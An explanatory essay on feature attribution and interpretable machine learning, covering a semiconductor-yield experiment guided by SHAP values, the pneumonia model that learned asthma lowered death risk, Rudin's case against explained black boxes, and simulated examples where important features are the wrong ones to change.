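The engineers' suggestion changed how the attributions were interpreted. The most important parameter, a measurement in process 25 labelled x₃₀₂, may have had no effect on the chips. It may only have indicated which machine was used, and so been correlated with failures without causing them, as owning a cigarette lighter is with lung cancer. Even if the engineers could have adjusted x₃₀₂, doing so might not have changed the yield. Switching machines, however, changes everything that differs between them, including any causes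 that nobody measured.

### The experiment on 24 wafers

The company took a new batch of 24 wafers, picked at random, and split it into four groups of six, or 372 chips each. One group went through the machines with the lowest attributions in both processes, one went through the favoured machines in both, and each of the other two used a favoured machine in only one process. This 2 × 2 factorial design measures the effect of changing each machine separately and both together. All the wafers went through identical machines in the other 198 processes, so differences elsewhere in the factory could not explain the results.

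| | Process 166 on QP233 | Process 166 on QP212 |
|---|---|---|
| Process 25 on QI613 | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Process 25 on QI615 | 50.6 | 86.0 |

An attribution led to an intervention that worked. Changing the etching machine alone raised the normalised yield by 47.5 units, changing the implantation machine alone raised it by 12.4, and changing both raised it by 47.8. The paper gives no margins of error, but a difference of more than 47 units between wafers from one batch is unlikely to be due to chance.

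So the process ranked second had by far the larger effect. Senoner and colleagues explain that process importance is an average over all past batches, so it depends on how often each machine was used as well as how bad it was. The worst implantation machines had handled a larger share of production than the worst etching machines. The attributions in the table give a rough idea of the shares. If a process's attributions average about zero over all batches, around one batch in six must have gone through QI613 or QI614, and at most one in nine through QP232 or QP233. A factory trying to raise its total output has good reason to start with a fault that affects more batches.

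That explains the ranking but not the sizes of the effects. The average attributions implied a gap between the worst and best machine of about 16 units for process 25 and 15 for process 166. In the experiment, the gaps were 12.4 and 47.5. For process 166, the attributions correctly indicated a much better etching machine but understated its advantage by a factor of about three, at least for this batch.

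The results for process 25 are harder to interpret. The better implantation machine added 12.4 units with the bad etching machine, but only 0.3 with the good one. Senoner and colleagues note that damaged chips cannot be restored, so the two effects are not additive. But permanent damage should produce the opposite pattern. Suppose that, of every 100 chips, the implantation machine ruins 20 and the etching machine ruins 50, with 10 chips ruined by both. Replacing only the implantation machine saves 10 chips, because the etching machine still ruins the other 10. Replacing it after fixing the etching machine saves all 20. If each machine always ruins the same chips, the second gain can never be smaller than the first.

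Either the implantation fault does most of its harm to wafers that later go through the bad etching machine, or the groups of six wafers differed by chance. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It strongly supports the change in process 166 but gives much weaker support to the change in process 25, which made almost no difference once the etching was right.

### What the yield improved on

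The headline result is that yield loss, the share of chips that fail, was 21.7% lower in the wafers that had both changes than the average for the 1,197 past batches. The company chose this comparison because it wanted to know how much it would gain over normal production. The difference between treated and untreated wafers within the experiment was much larger. ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence*, a news article about the study, reports an error rate four times higher in the control group. But the control group had deliberately been sent through the worst machine for each process, and most of the factory's batches had gone through neither of those machines.

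The normalised yields give nearly the same figure:

(86.0 − 82.1) / (100 − 82.1) ≈ 22%.

This smaller gain of 3.9 units is the one that matters to the business, but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from comparing six wafers from one new batch with the average of past production, and yields varied so much between batches that a difference of this size is not unusual. Nearly half of the past batches had done as well as the treated wafers without any change. The treated wafers were about as good as a typical batch, as one would expect if the new routing prevents bad batches but does little for good ones. To measure the gain over normal production, the company would have needed to run many batches with the new routing alongside many with the old.

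Hitachi ABB then used the method on a different chip, chosen for its unexplained low yield. The method identified two etching processes, and the engineers made a change to each. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June. The comparison included thousands of chips and the improvement lasted throughout the two months, so it was almost certainly real. Its cause is less certain, because the company kept no part of production on the old settings as a control, although the ETH Board's article describes this reduction of over 50% as the result of "one experiment". New materials or maintenance that summer could have contributed, and a product chosen for its poor yield may partly recover without any changes.

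### Particles and scratches

After the experiment, the researchers showed the results to the factory's managers and production experts, who suggested why the machines differed. QI613 and QI614 tended to shed particles onto the wafers during implantation. One type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafer and damaged the chips at four positions. QP212 did not have this problem.

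Neither explanation came from the SHAP values, which had identified only processes and machines. The experts had an advantage at this stage because they knew which machines to think about and already had the results. Their account of the scratches is convincing because anyone can check it by looking for failed chips at those four positions. The particle explanation is less well established because the implantation machine mattered little in half of the experiment.

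If engineers know why a machine lowers yield, they may be able to fix it instead of avoiding it, for example by repairing a loading mechanism or cleaning out a source of particles. Knowing the cause also matters for the new routing, which moves the bad machines to other processes. Senoner and colleagues consider this safe because the model showed no influence on yield in those processes. But a machine that scratches wafers in one process may scratch them in another, and an engineer would want to know whether a scratch does harm at that stage.

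This kind of analysis would miss a fault that affects every batch equally. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. Because the temperature never varies, it cannot explain why some batches are worse than others, and its attribution will be zero. The method can help a factory repeat its better results, but the factory would have to vary the oven temperature deliberately to find a better setting that it has never tried.

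### What simpler methods found

Senoner and colleagues argue that the black box was necessary because standard methods missed process 166. Only one of the 3,614 parameters, x₃₀₂ in process 25, had a correlation with yield stronger than 0.25, at 0.54. The most important parameter in process 166 had a correlation of 0.09. They also fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. It kept only x₃₀₂, and adding squared parameters and interactions between parameters did not help. For the second product, the lasso discarded every parameter.

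They also tried a single decision tree, which a person can read from top to bottom. It predicted yield almost as well as the black box, with an average error of 6.7 units against 6.2, but its branches implied that QP233 did no harm, and the experiment showed that it did. A random forest led to the same two processes and two machines as the gradient-boosted trees, so the result did not depend on one particular black box.

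These comparisons make a good case for the method. The linear methods found the process that had little effect in the experiment and missed the one that had a large effect. But they all searched for patterns in the measured parameters, while the remedy was to switch machines. The obvious alternative is therefore a table of average yield by machine for each of the 200 processes, which requires no model.

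Chip makers have long used such tables, in what they call tool commonality analysis. Kong (2002), in *Tool commonality analysis for yield enhancement*, already called it a proven technique for looking for machines that bad batches had in common. Tu, Lee and Lu (2009), in *A Novel Statistical Method for Automatically Partitioning Tools*, describe a Taiwanese case that closely resembles the one in Lenzburg. They compared the test results of 439 lots (batches) according to which of six machines had handled them at a problematic step. Two machines stood out, and engineers then discovered that both used a contaminated chemical that the other four did not use. As in Lenzburg, a statistical comparison identified the machines and people found the cause, but this comparison did not use a black box or SHAP.

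The Hitachi ABB study contains some evidence that a table would have worked there. Among the 240 held-out batches, those that went through both favoured machines had an average yield 22.7 units higher than the rest. This comparison uses the yields themselves, not SHAP values. The gap is almost twice the standard deviation between batches, so it would be hard to overlook.

However, Senoner and colleagues made this comparison only after the model had narrowed 200 processes down to two. Someone starting from the full table would have to find those two among many false leads, since testing each process separately at the usual 5% threshold would make about ten look suspicious by chance alone. Hsu, Chen and Fan (2012), in *Identifying Ill Tool Combinations via Gibbs Sampler for Semiconductor Manufacturing Yield Diagnosis*, report that in industrial practice the true cause is usually not at the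 top of the list. One reason is that batches that share a faulty machine at one step may also share a working machine at another, which then looks equally bad. Another is that some faults appear only when two particular machines handle the same wafer, and a table that considers machines one at a time can miss them.

The SHAP averages have an advantage in the first situation, because they count only the part of the predicted yield credited to the process being studied, whereas a table counts the whole yield. But an ordinary regression on which machines each batch used can also separate machines that overlap, provided the overlap is not complete, and Hsu and colleagues cite earlier methods that did this. The second situation does not seem to have arisen in process 166, where the better machine did much better with either implantation machine.

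A table of yields by machine would therefore probably have put QP232 and QP233 near the top, and a regression on the machines seems a fairer comparison for the black box than a lasso on pressures and gas flows. Senoner and colleagues did not report trying either. The journal offers replication files, so an outside researcher may be able to try both. Until someone does, the experiment is good evidence that SHAP values led to a useful change, but weak evidence that a simpler method would not have.

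Tables do fail in harder cases. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, studied a sudden rise in one type of defect at a research factory in Albany, New York. They had 572 wafers and 23,498 measurements, but 94% of the values were missing because the factory measures only a sample of wafers at each step. When they tested the measurements one at a time, most had too few values to be reliable, and they found no clear cause.

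### Attributions in later factory studies

Miyaguchi and colleagues also object to how factories use Shapley values, and Idé and Miyaguchi (2025) cite the Hitachi ABB study as one example in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis*. Shapley values average over every order of features, which means running the model on impossible production histories, such as a wafer with a pattern that was never etched. The result also depends on a baseline that somebody has to choose. Miyaguchi and colleagues propose adding the measurements only in production order. Each step's credit is then the change in the prediction when its measurement becomes known, with later measurements filled in from similar wafers.

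This objection is a sound criticism of the numbers, and it may partly explain why the SHAP averages in Lenzburg were so far from the measured effect of the etching machine. It weakens the study's practical conclusion less, because that conclusion rests on the wafer yields. An experiment can show that a recommendation was right even if the calculation behind it was questionable, just as it can confirm a lucky guess. The two recommendations in Lenzburg are too few to show how often such attributions identify the right machine.

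More field experiments would help, as some later studies use attributions to recommend changes but don't test them. Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 7,990 records from a line that moulds plastic trim for car windscreens. They used SHAP to choose the most important settings, then varied each one in the model to find the range with the fewest predicted defects. They report that the defect rate falls from 1.00% to 0.21% with one model and 0.13% with another. These rates were calculated from past records, and nobody changed the settings on the line. The held-out half of the data contained only 40 defective parts, of which the models detected 15. With so few defects, some ranges of settings will look almost defect-free by chance, and others may look good because the factory happened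 to use them on days when the material was better.

In other evaluations, experts give their opinion of the explanations. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) used SHAP to explain why a program recommended certain settings for an industrial grinding machine. Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine found the explanations helpful and accurate. This is informal evidence that the explanations made sense to people who know the equipment, but it does not show that the recommended settings improve the grinding. Experiments such as the one in *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) show that explanations can help factory inspectors spot defects, but the inspectors judge finished products and do not change how the products are made.

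Senoner now runs EthonAI, which sells software based on this idea for tracing the causes of factory defects. Siemens, an EthonAI customer, claims in a promotional article, *When machines understand their own mistakes*, that the software recognises "true cause-and-effect logic" and credits it with up to 80% less scrap. The article gives no baseline for the 80%. Senoner and his co-authors were more cautious in the 2022 paper, where they wrote that their method works from correlations, cannot guarantee causality, and needs an experiment to show whether a change improves quality.

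## Pneumonia and asthma: a true pattern that would have harmed patients

Unlike the factory in Lenzburg, a hospital cannot test a prediction by experiment if that means sending seriously ill people home. Researchers in Pittsburgh faced this problem in the 1990s, when models trained on pneumonia patients linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, and a test on held-out patients would have confirmed it, but using it to decide whom to admit could have killed people.

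### The patients and the models

The project aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The records contained 46 features, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, a set of if-then rules, and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

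Cooper and colleagues ranked the test patients by predicted risk and counted the deaths among those ranked safest. In the safest 30%, about 1,300 people, fewer than 1.5% died, whichever model was used. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, and the researchers estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and any other model would take at least 27,000 patients. However, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project.

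The neural network's lead looked much larger in a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports an AUC of 0.863 for the neural network and 0.774 for logistic regression. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 with fewer training cases, and the researchers suspected that its variable-selection method had caused the drop. The if-then rules scored 0.851, so a readable model came close to the neural network even in this dataset.

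### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that produced the rules. A typical rule predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison had 90 to 427 rules, which is a lot to read, but a doctor could judge each rule separately.

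One rule assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. This contradicted what doctors know about asthma, and the project team recognised it as dangerous. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals that relied on this pattern to decide admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

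Some invented numbers show how this can happen even if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous at every level of care:

| | Share given intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 95% | 6% | 20% | 6.7% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

A model given data on asthma but not on treatment can learn only the last column. It correctly predicts fewer deaths among asthmatics as long as doctors keep treating them as before. Prescience's training records carried the same risk.

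The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight. They assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network might therefore recommend sending them home. The team set the neural network aside and went ahead only with models they could read.

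Much of this story depends on the 2015 account by Caruana and colleagues, which gives no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care. Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper prints the asthma rule, but both state the assumption it violated, that a patient with a low risk of death in hospital would also have a low risk at home.

Even with better data, researchers could not easily avoid assuming that patients treated in hospital would have done equally well at home. In the 2005 study, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, of whom only five died or became severely ill. However, 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues had to make this assumption about them. That paper, which Caruana co-wrote, still argued for seeking the most accurate model possible.

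### A model that an expert can edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Theirs also allowed some contributions from pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve that the algorithm builds from many small decision trees using only feature j. The algorithm then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. The final model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs, so a doctor could inspect all of it as 56 graphs. The graph for age, for example, rises from about −0.25 below 50 to 0.35 above 85. These values are in log-odds, so the odds of dying are about 1.8 times as high for the oldest patients as for the youngest, if their other features are the same and the paired terms do not differ.

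The graphs are faithful to the model because it computes its predictions from them. The model was also no less accurate than the other methods in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the same work, reports that the model matched the best neural networks from the 1990s.

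The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that was lower for patients with asthma than for those without. An expert can delete or redraw the graph. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change the average log odds. Deletion is also safer than retraining without the asthma feature, because retraining could shift part of the pattern to a correlated feature such as wheezing.

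Deleting the graph removes asthma's effect on the predicted risk, but the prediction is still too low if asthmatics are at higher risk without intensive care. The expert then has to raise their predicted risk by an amount that cannot be estimated from the data. Either change would probably lower the model's score on held-out records, because the asthmatics in those records also received intensive care, so someone choosing models by AUC alone would prefer the unrepaired one.

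The graphs also revealed problems that the project's researchers had missed in the 1990s, even though they had readable models. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because the database listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, meaning that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. Finding such problems in a readable model still required someone to look at the right graph and know enough to doubt it.

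### Discovery or artefact

The graph would look the same if asthma really did protect people from dying of pneumonia. It shows the association correctly, but not its cause. Caruana and colleagues make the same point about a jump in risk at age 67, which could be due to retirement, a change of insurance, a correlation with something unmeasured, or chance.

Record-keeping, as well as treatment, could have produced the asthma pattern. The database used the same code for patients without asthma and patients whose records did not mention it. If staff recorded asthma less often when patients arrived too ill to give a medical history, the recorded asthmatics would be a healthier group, and asthma would look protective even if everyone received identical care.

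There is also some evidence that faster care was only part of the reason patients with asthma died less often. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjusting for other differences, patients with stable asthma had a lower rate of death over 28 days than those without asthma (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.97). All of these patients were already critically ill, so quicker admission to intensive care cannot fully explain the difference. However, patients having an acute asthma attack were more likely to die in intensive care.

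*Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of Spanish studies of COVID-19, found that among hospital patients, asthmatics had 27% lower odds of death. Neither study is conclusive, because doctors may admit asthmatics to a ward or to intensive care when they are less ill than other patients, which would make their risk look lower in both studies. COVID-19 and sepsis may also behave differently from the pneumonia of the 1980s. But the results make it harder to dismiss the pattern as obviously false.

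To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how ill each patient was on arrival, what treatment each received and when, and whether anyone had asked about asthma. They could then compare asthmatics with other patients who were equally ill and received the same care. If the advantage disappeared, treatment or record-keeping would be the likely cause. If it remained, a protective effect would become more plausible, although doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing treatments could still confound the comparison.

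An experiment that randomly sent patients home or to hospital would answer the question about admission, but Cooper and colleagues rejected it in 1997 as unethical. They proposed randomising the doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model, and comparing how many patients each group treated at home and how those patients fared. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of this general kind with 1,743 patients, in which a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Such a trial tests whether a decision aid is safe on average, so it could miss harm to a small group such as asthmatics unless the researchers reported that group's results separately.

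Until such evidence exists, an expert has to decide what to do with a surprising pattern, and the right choice depends on how the pattern will be used. For admissions, the Pittsburgh team was right to reject the asthma rule even if it was partly true. Wrongly sending an asthmatic home could be fatal, whereas an unnecessary hospital stay cost about $7,100 in 1994, based on figures in the 2005 paper. In medical research, rejecting a surprising pattern could mean missing a discovery, and experts who delete every graph that contradicts their training will learn nothing new from the model. A sensible compromise is to remove the pattern from the model that makes recommendations and investigate it separately.

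### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

The pneumonia team chose readable models because they could not inspect the neural network. Methods such as SHAP now offer a way to inspect it, and a SHAP plot might well have revealed the asthma pattern. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that people making decisions with serious consequences should use a model that is interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain a black box.

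Her main objection is that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box. If it reproduced everything the black box computes, it could replace the black box. An explanation simple enough to be useful must therefore be wrong or incomplete somewhere, and its reader cannot tell where. One that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Even when the predictions agree, the explanation may use different features. For example, a simple model built to match a black box's predictions of reoffending might use race when the black box uses age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

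This criticism applies most directly to explanations that imitate the black box, such as LIME's. SHAP values are exact answers to a narrower question, but they also leave out most of what the model does. With SHAP values, the Pittsburgh team would also have had no single graph to edit.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate than black boxes when the data consist of meaningful features, as medical records do. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs and has a secret formula. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three.

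Rudin also argues that interpretable models can lead to better accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let the team correct errors in the data, which improved performance more. She says a well-designed interpretable model might also find the hidden patterns that only a black box seems able to find, though she accepts that building one can require hard computation and expert help. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least making sellers report how well interpretable models perform.

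### How much accuracy is lost

Recent comparisons support Rudin for many datasets, but the result depends heavily on which interpretable model is tested. *XNNTab* (2025) tested a neural network designed to be interpretable on seven datasets. On one of them, boosted trees scored 0.942 on a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, the interpretable network 0.878, a decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression only 0.476. On another dataset, all four scored between 0.78 and 0.82. Replacing a black box with the simplest available model can therefore lose very little accuracy or a great deal, so the two need to be compared on the data in question.

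*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For classification, such as predicting whether a patient will die, there was no stable ranking of methods, and a dataset's properties did not reliably indicate which method would do best. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. These results support Rudin's warning about effort. They do not measure any loss of accuracy relative to black-box models, because the study compared interpretable methods only with each other.

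The gap is now small even against tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaced the last stage of such a network with a weighted comparison to training cases. On 55 datasets, average accuracy stayed within 0.12 percentage points of a version with an ordinary neural-network final stage. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) fit a new linear formula for each case. Its method trailed a leading foundation model by 1.1 points over 386 evaluations and beat CatBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, in 266 of them.

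These newer methods are interpretable in a weaker sense than the additive model of 2015. The first would show a doctor which past patients influenced a prediction, but not that asthma had lowered the predicted risk. The second would show a coefficient for asthma, but a black box selects the similar patients and supplies the predictions to which the formula is fitted. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients do not explain those steps. Because the formula changes from case to case, an expert also cannot remove a dangerous pattern by correcting one graph. Caruana and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when they applied their additive model to hospital readmissions. The model matched boosted trees almost exactly (AUC 0.7833 against 0.7835), but it had more than 4,000 terms, so they examined only the most important ones for three patients.

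All of these comparisons measure accuracy on records from the same source as the training data, where using the asthma pattern makes a model more accurate. Some of a black box's remaining advantage in accuracy may come from patterns that a doctor would want to remove. If so, losing that part of the advantage would not harm patients.

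## Customer renewals and loan applications: why an important feature may be the wrong one to change

Researchers could not easily find out why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often, because nobody knew everything that affected the patients' survival. In a simulation, the programmer sets the causes, so anyone can check an explanation against them. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, does this for an imaginary company that sells software subscriptions. The article, which Scott Lundberg co-wrote, is part of SHAP's own documentation.

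### Discounts, advertising and bug reports

The program creates 10,000 customers and gives each a probability of renewing. The strongest influence on renewal is how much the customer needs the product, but the model receives neither that feature nor the number of bugs each customer ran into. It receives eight others: the discount offered, advertising spent on the customer, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, interactions with the company, sales calls and the state of the regional economy. Dillon and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on these features and computed SHAP values. By those values, the three most important features were discount, advertising and reported bugs.

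A manager who wanted more renewals would naturally start with those three, and would be wrong about all of them.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect of changing it | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts go with fewer predicted renewals | Slightly more renewals | Sales staff offer more to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising | More spending goes with more predicted renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
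| Bugs reported | More reports go with more predicted renewals | None (running into bugs slightly lowers renewals) | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |

The published code shows how easily need can hide the benefit of a discount. The largest possible discount, 50%, multiplies the odds of renewal by about 1.2. An increase of one standard deviation in need multiplies them by about 3.5, and need also determines much of the discount. The model therefore learns that a large discount signals an uninterested customer.

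The advertising error has a different cause. Usage and the date of the last upgrade are both in the data, so the model has all the information it needs to get advertising right. But the training algorithm favours simple models, and advertising spend summarises both features in one column, so the trees use it in place of the causes. This doesn't reduce accuracy. The error is the hardest of the three to notice. An engineer would reject a proposal to add bugs, but a finding that advertising works looks sensible, and the company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

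The model can still be useful for its original purpose, predicting renewals. Customers who report many bugs do renew more often, so a finance department forecasting next year's revenue should want a model that uses this pattern.

SHAP is right about the economy, which raises both predicted and actual renewals. The program draws this feature independently of everything else, so SHAP cannot credit its effect to another feature, and no hidden cause can distort the result. The data can show whether a feature is independent of the other recorded features, but only knowledge of the business can rule out a hidden cause. Such independence is rare unless somebody randomises the feature.

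The SHAP values for sales calls have the right sign but understate the calls' total effect, which a manager needs to know when deciding whether to make more of them. In the code, a call adds 0.035 to the log odds of renewal directly, 0.105 by leading to further interactions and about 0.126 by increasing the customer's need for the product. A model that also has the number of interactions as an input attributes much of the calls' effect to interactions.

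### Observing a value and setting it

The errors about discounts and bugs come from confusing two averages. The first is the average outcome among cases where a feature happens to have a certain value, written E[Y | X = x]. The second is the average outcome if somebody set the feature to that value in every case, written E[Y | do(X = x)]. A predictive model estimates the first, but deciding what to change requires the second.

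Suppose a company has 1,000 customers with a high need for its product and 1,000 with a low need, and its sales staff give most of their discounts to the low-need customers.

| | Received a discount | Received none | Renewal rate with discount | Renewal rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need | 200 | 800 | 90% | 80% |
| Low need | 800 | 200 | 40% | 30% |

A discount raises renewals by ten percentage points in both groups. But among all the customers who received one, the renewal rate is

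0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%,

and among those who did not it is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

If the company gave everyone a discount, half the recipients would have a high need, and the renewal rate would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. If it gave nobody a discount, the rate would be 55%. Giving discounts therefore raises the renewal rate by 10 points, even though the customers who currently get them renew at a rate 20 points lower than those who don't.

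With Z for the confounder, here the customer's need, the two averages are

E[Y | X = x] = Σ E[Y | x, z] · P(z | x),

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | x, z] · P(z),

where both sums run over the values of Z. They differ only in the weights. The first uses the mix of customers who actually received the discount, and the second uses the mix in the whole population. The second formula is valid only if Z includes every confounder, so that within each group the discounts are as good as random.

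A model trained only on discounts would predict 50% for customers who have one and 60% on average, so the SHAP value of a discount would be −10 points. That value faithfully describes an accurate model. If the company also recorded need, a model could learn that a discount adds ten points in each group, and the marginal SHAP values would show the same difference. The problem is the missing column, which no improvement in the explanation method can fix.

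In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) built a medical simulation in which feature importance is similarly misleading about what to change. Their black box predicted kidney disease with an AUC of 0.80. Insulin had the highest SHAP importance although it had no effect on the disease. Diabetes, which was not among the model's inputs, led to both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions. Stopping insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably harm the patient. Smoking did cause the disease but ranked last, because it acted through high blood pressure, which the model already had as an input.

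The SHAP values for age even had the wrong sign, because of how patients were selected rather than because of a confounder. In the simulation, age raises the risk of kidney disease, but the data covered only people in hospital. Older people are admitted for many other reasons, so a young patient is more likely than an older one to have kidney disease. Since age and kidney disease both make admission more likely, restricting the data to hospital patients created a negative association between them that does not exist in the general population.

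### What double machine learning can repair

When the data contain the confounders, statisticians can adjust for them. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which takes three steps. To estimate the effect of advertising, they first train a model to predict advertising spend from the other features. They then train a second model to predict renewal from those same features. Finally, they subtract each prediction from the actual value and fit a straight line to what is left over:

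slope = Σ (advertising left over × renewal left over) / Σ (advertising left over)².

The calculation tests whether customers who received more advertising than their usage and upgrade date predict also renewed more often than those facts predict. If the other features include every confounder, the difference between actual and predicted advertising is effectively random, so any relation between it and the corresponding difference in renewals is an effect of advertising.

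The method correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect (p = 0.85). With real data, such a result would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate is imprecise. In this program, usage and the upgrade date determine the advertising budget to within about 5%, which leaves little variation from which to estimate advertising's effect. A company in this position would have to vary its budget deliberately to distinguish useless advertising from moderately useful advertising.

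For discounts, double machine learning fails in the same way as SHAP. It estimates a large negative effect even after adjusting for the other seven features, because customer need is not among them. The part of the discount that those seven features don't predict still reflects the salesperson's opinion of the customer.

The analyst also has to decide which features to adjust for. Adjusting for interactions would hide most of the benefit of a sales call, since interactions are one of the ways in which a call works. When Dillon and colleagues left them out and used sales calls as the only feature, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect. They advise adjusting for a feature when in doubt, because an unnecessary adjustment tends to hide real effects, while a missing one tends to produce false ones. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the kidney example is an exception. Adjusting for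 a shared consequence can produce a false effect or reverse the sign of a real one, so the analyst has to know which features are causes and which are consequences, and usually can't learn this from the data alone.

If an important confounder is unmeasured, the company needs some source of randomness. It could assign discounts at random, much as the factory in Lenzburg split a batch of wafers between machines. If it cannot randomise a feature directly, it may be able to randomise an encouragement, such as an e-mail inviting some customers to try a new function. It may also be able to compare customers just above and just below a fixed cut-off for an offer.

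### Loan applicants and the model's score

A refused borrower usually wants to know what to change. In an experiment on loan data from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender, Chen and colleagues found that marginal SHAP values were a good guide to which features to reset to lower an applicant's predicted risk of default.

The experiment measured success by the model's own prediction. No borrower changed anything, so it could not show whether anyone would have become more likely to repay. The features included age, the number of open bank accounts and the amount requested. Applicants cannot change their age, and closing a bank account may not affect their ability to repay. Asking for a smaller loan probably would make repayment easier. All three changes could improve the score, but the SHAP values do not show which ones an applicant could make or which would make repayment easier.

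*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score, which lenders call gaming. This exploits the difference between observing a feature and changing it, because people with a certain pattern of accounts may repay reliably for other reasons.

American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, usually no more than four. The official commentary suggests finding the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In a linear scoring model, this is the same calculation as a marginal SHAP value. It is a good way to tell applicants what counted against them, but it was not designed to identify the easiest or most useful thing to change.

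A counterfactual explanation is closer to advice because it describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra $5,000 of income. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identified four assumptions people make when they treat either kind of explanation as useful guidance.

Counterfactual explanations assume that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to three times their years in their current job, and approves scores of 60 or more. Someone who earns $45,000 and has been in their job for three years scores 54. The counterfactual explanation is that they would have been approved with $6,000 more income. If they take a new job at $53,000, their years in the job return to zero and their score falls to 53. If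 they stay another year and get a raise of only $3,000, they score 60 and qualify. The explanation was correct about the formula, but a person's income rarely changes without other features changing too.

Another assumption is that the data provide a common scale for different features. To find the "smallest" change, a program has to treat some amount of income as equivalent to a year of employment, and it usually calculates that amount from the spread of each feature in the training data. A year might be equivalent to $5,000 in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person.

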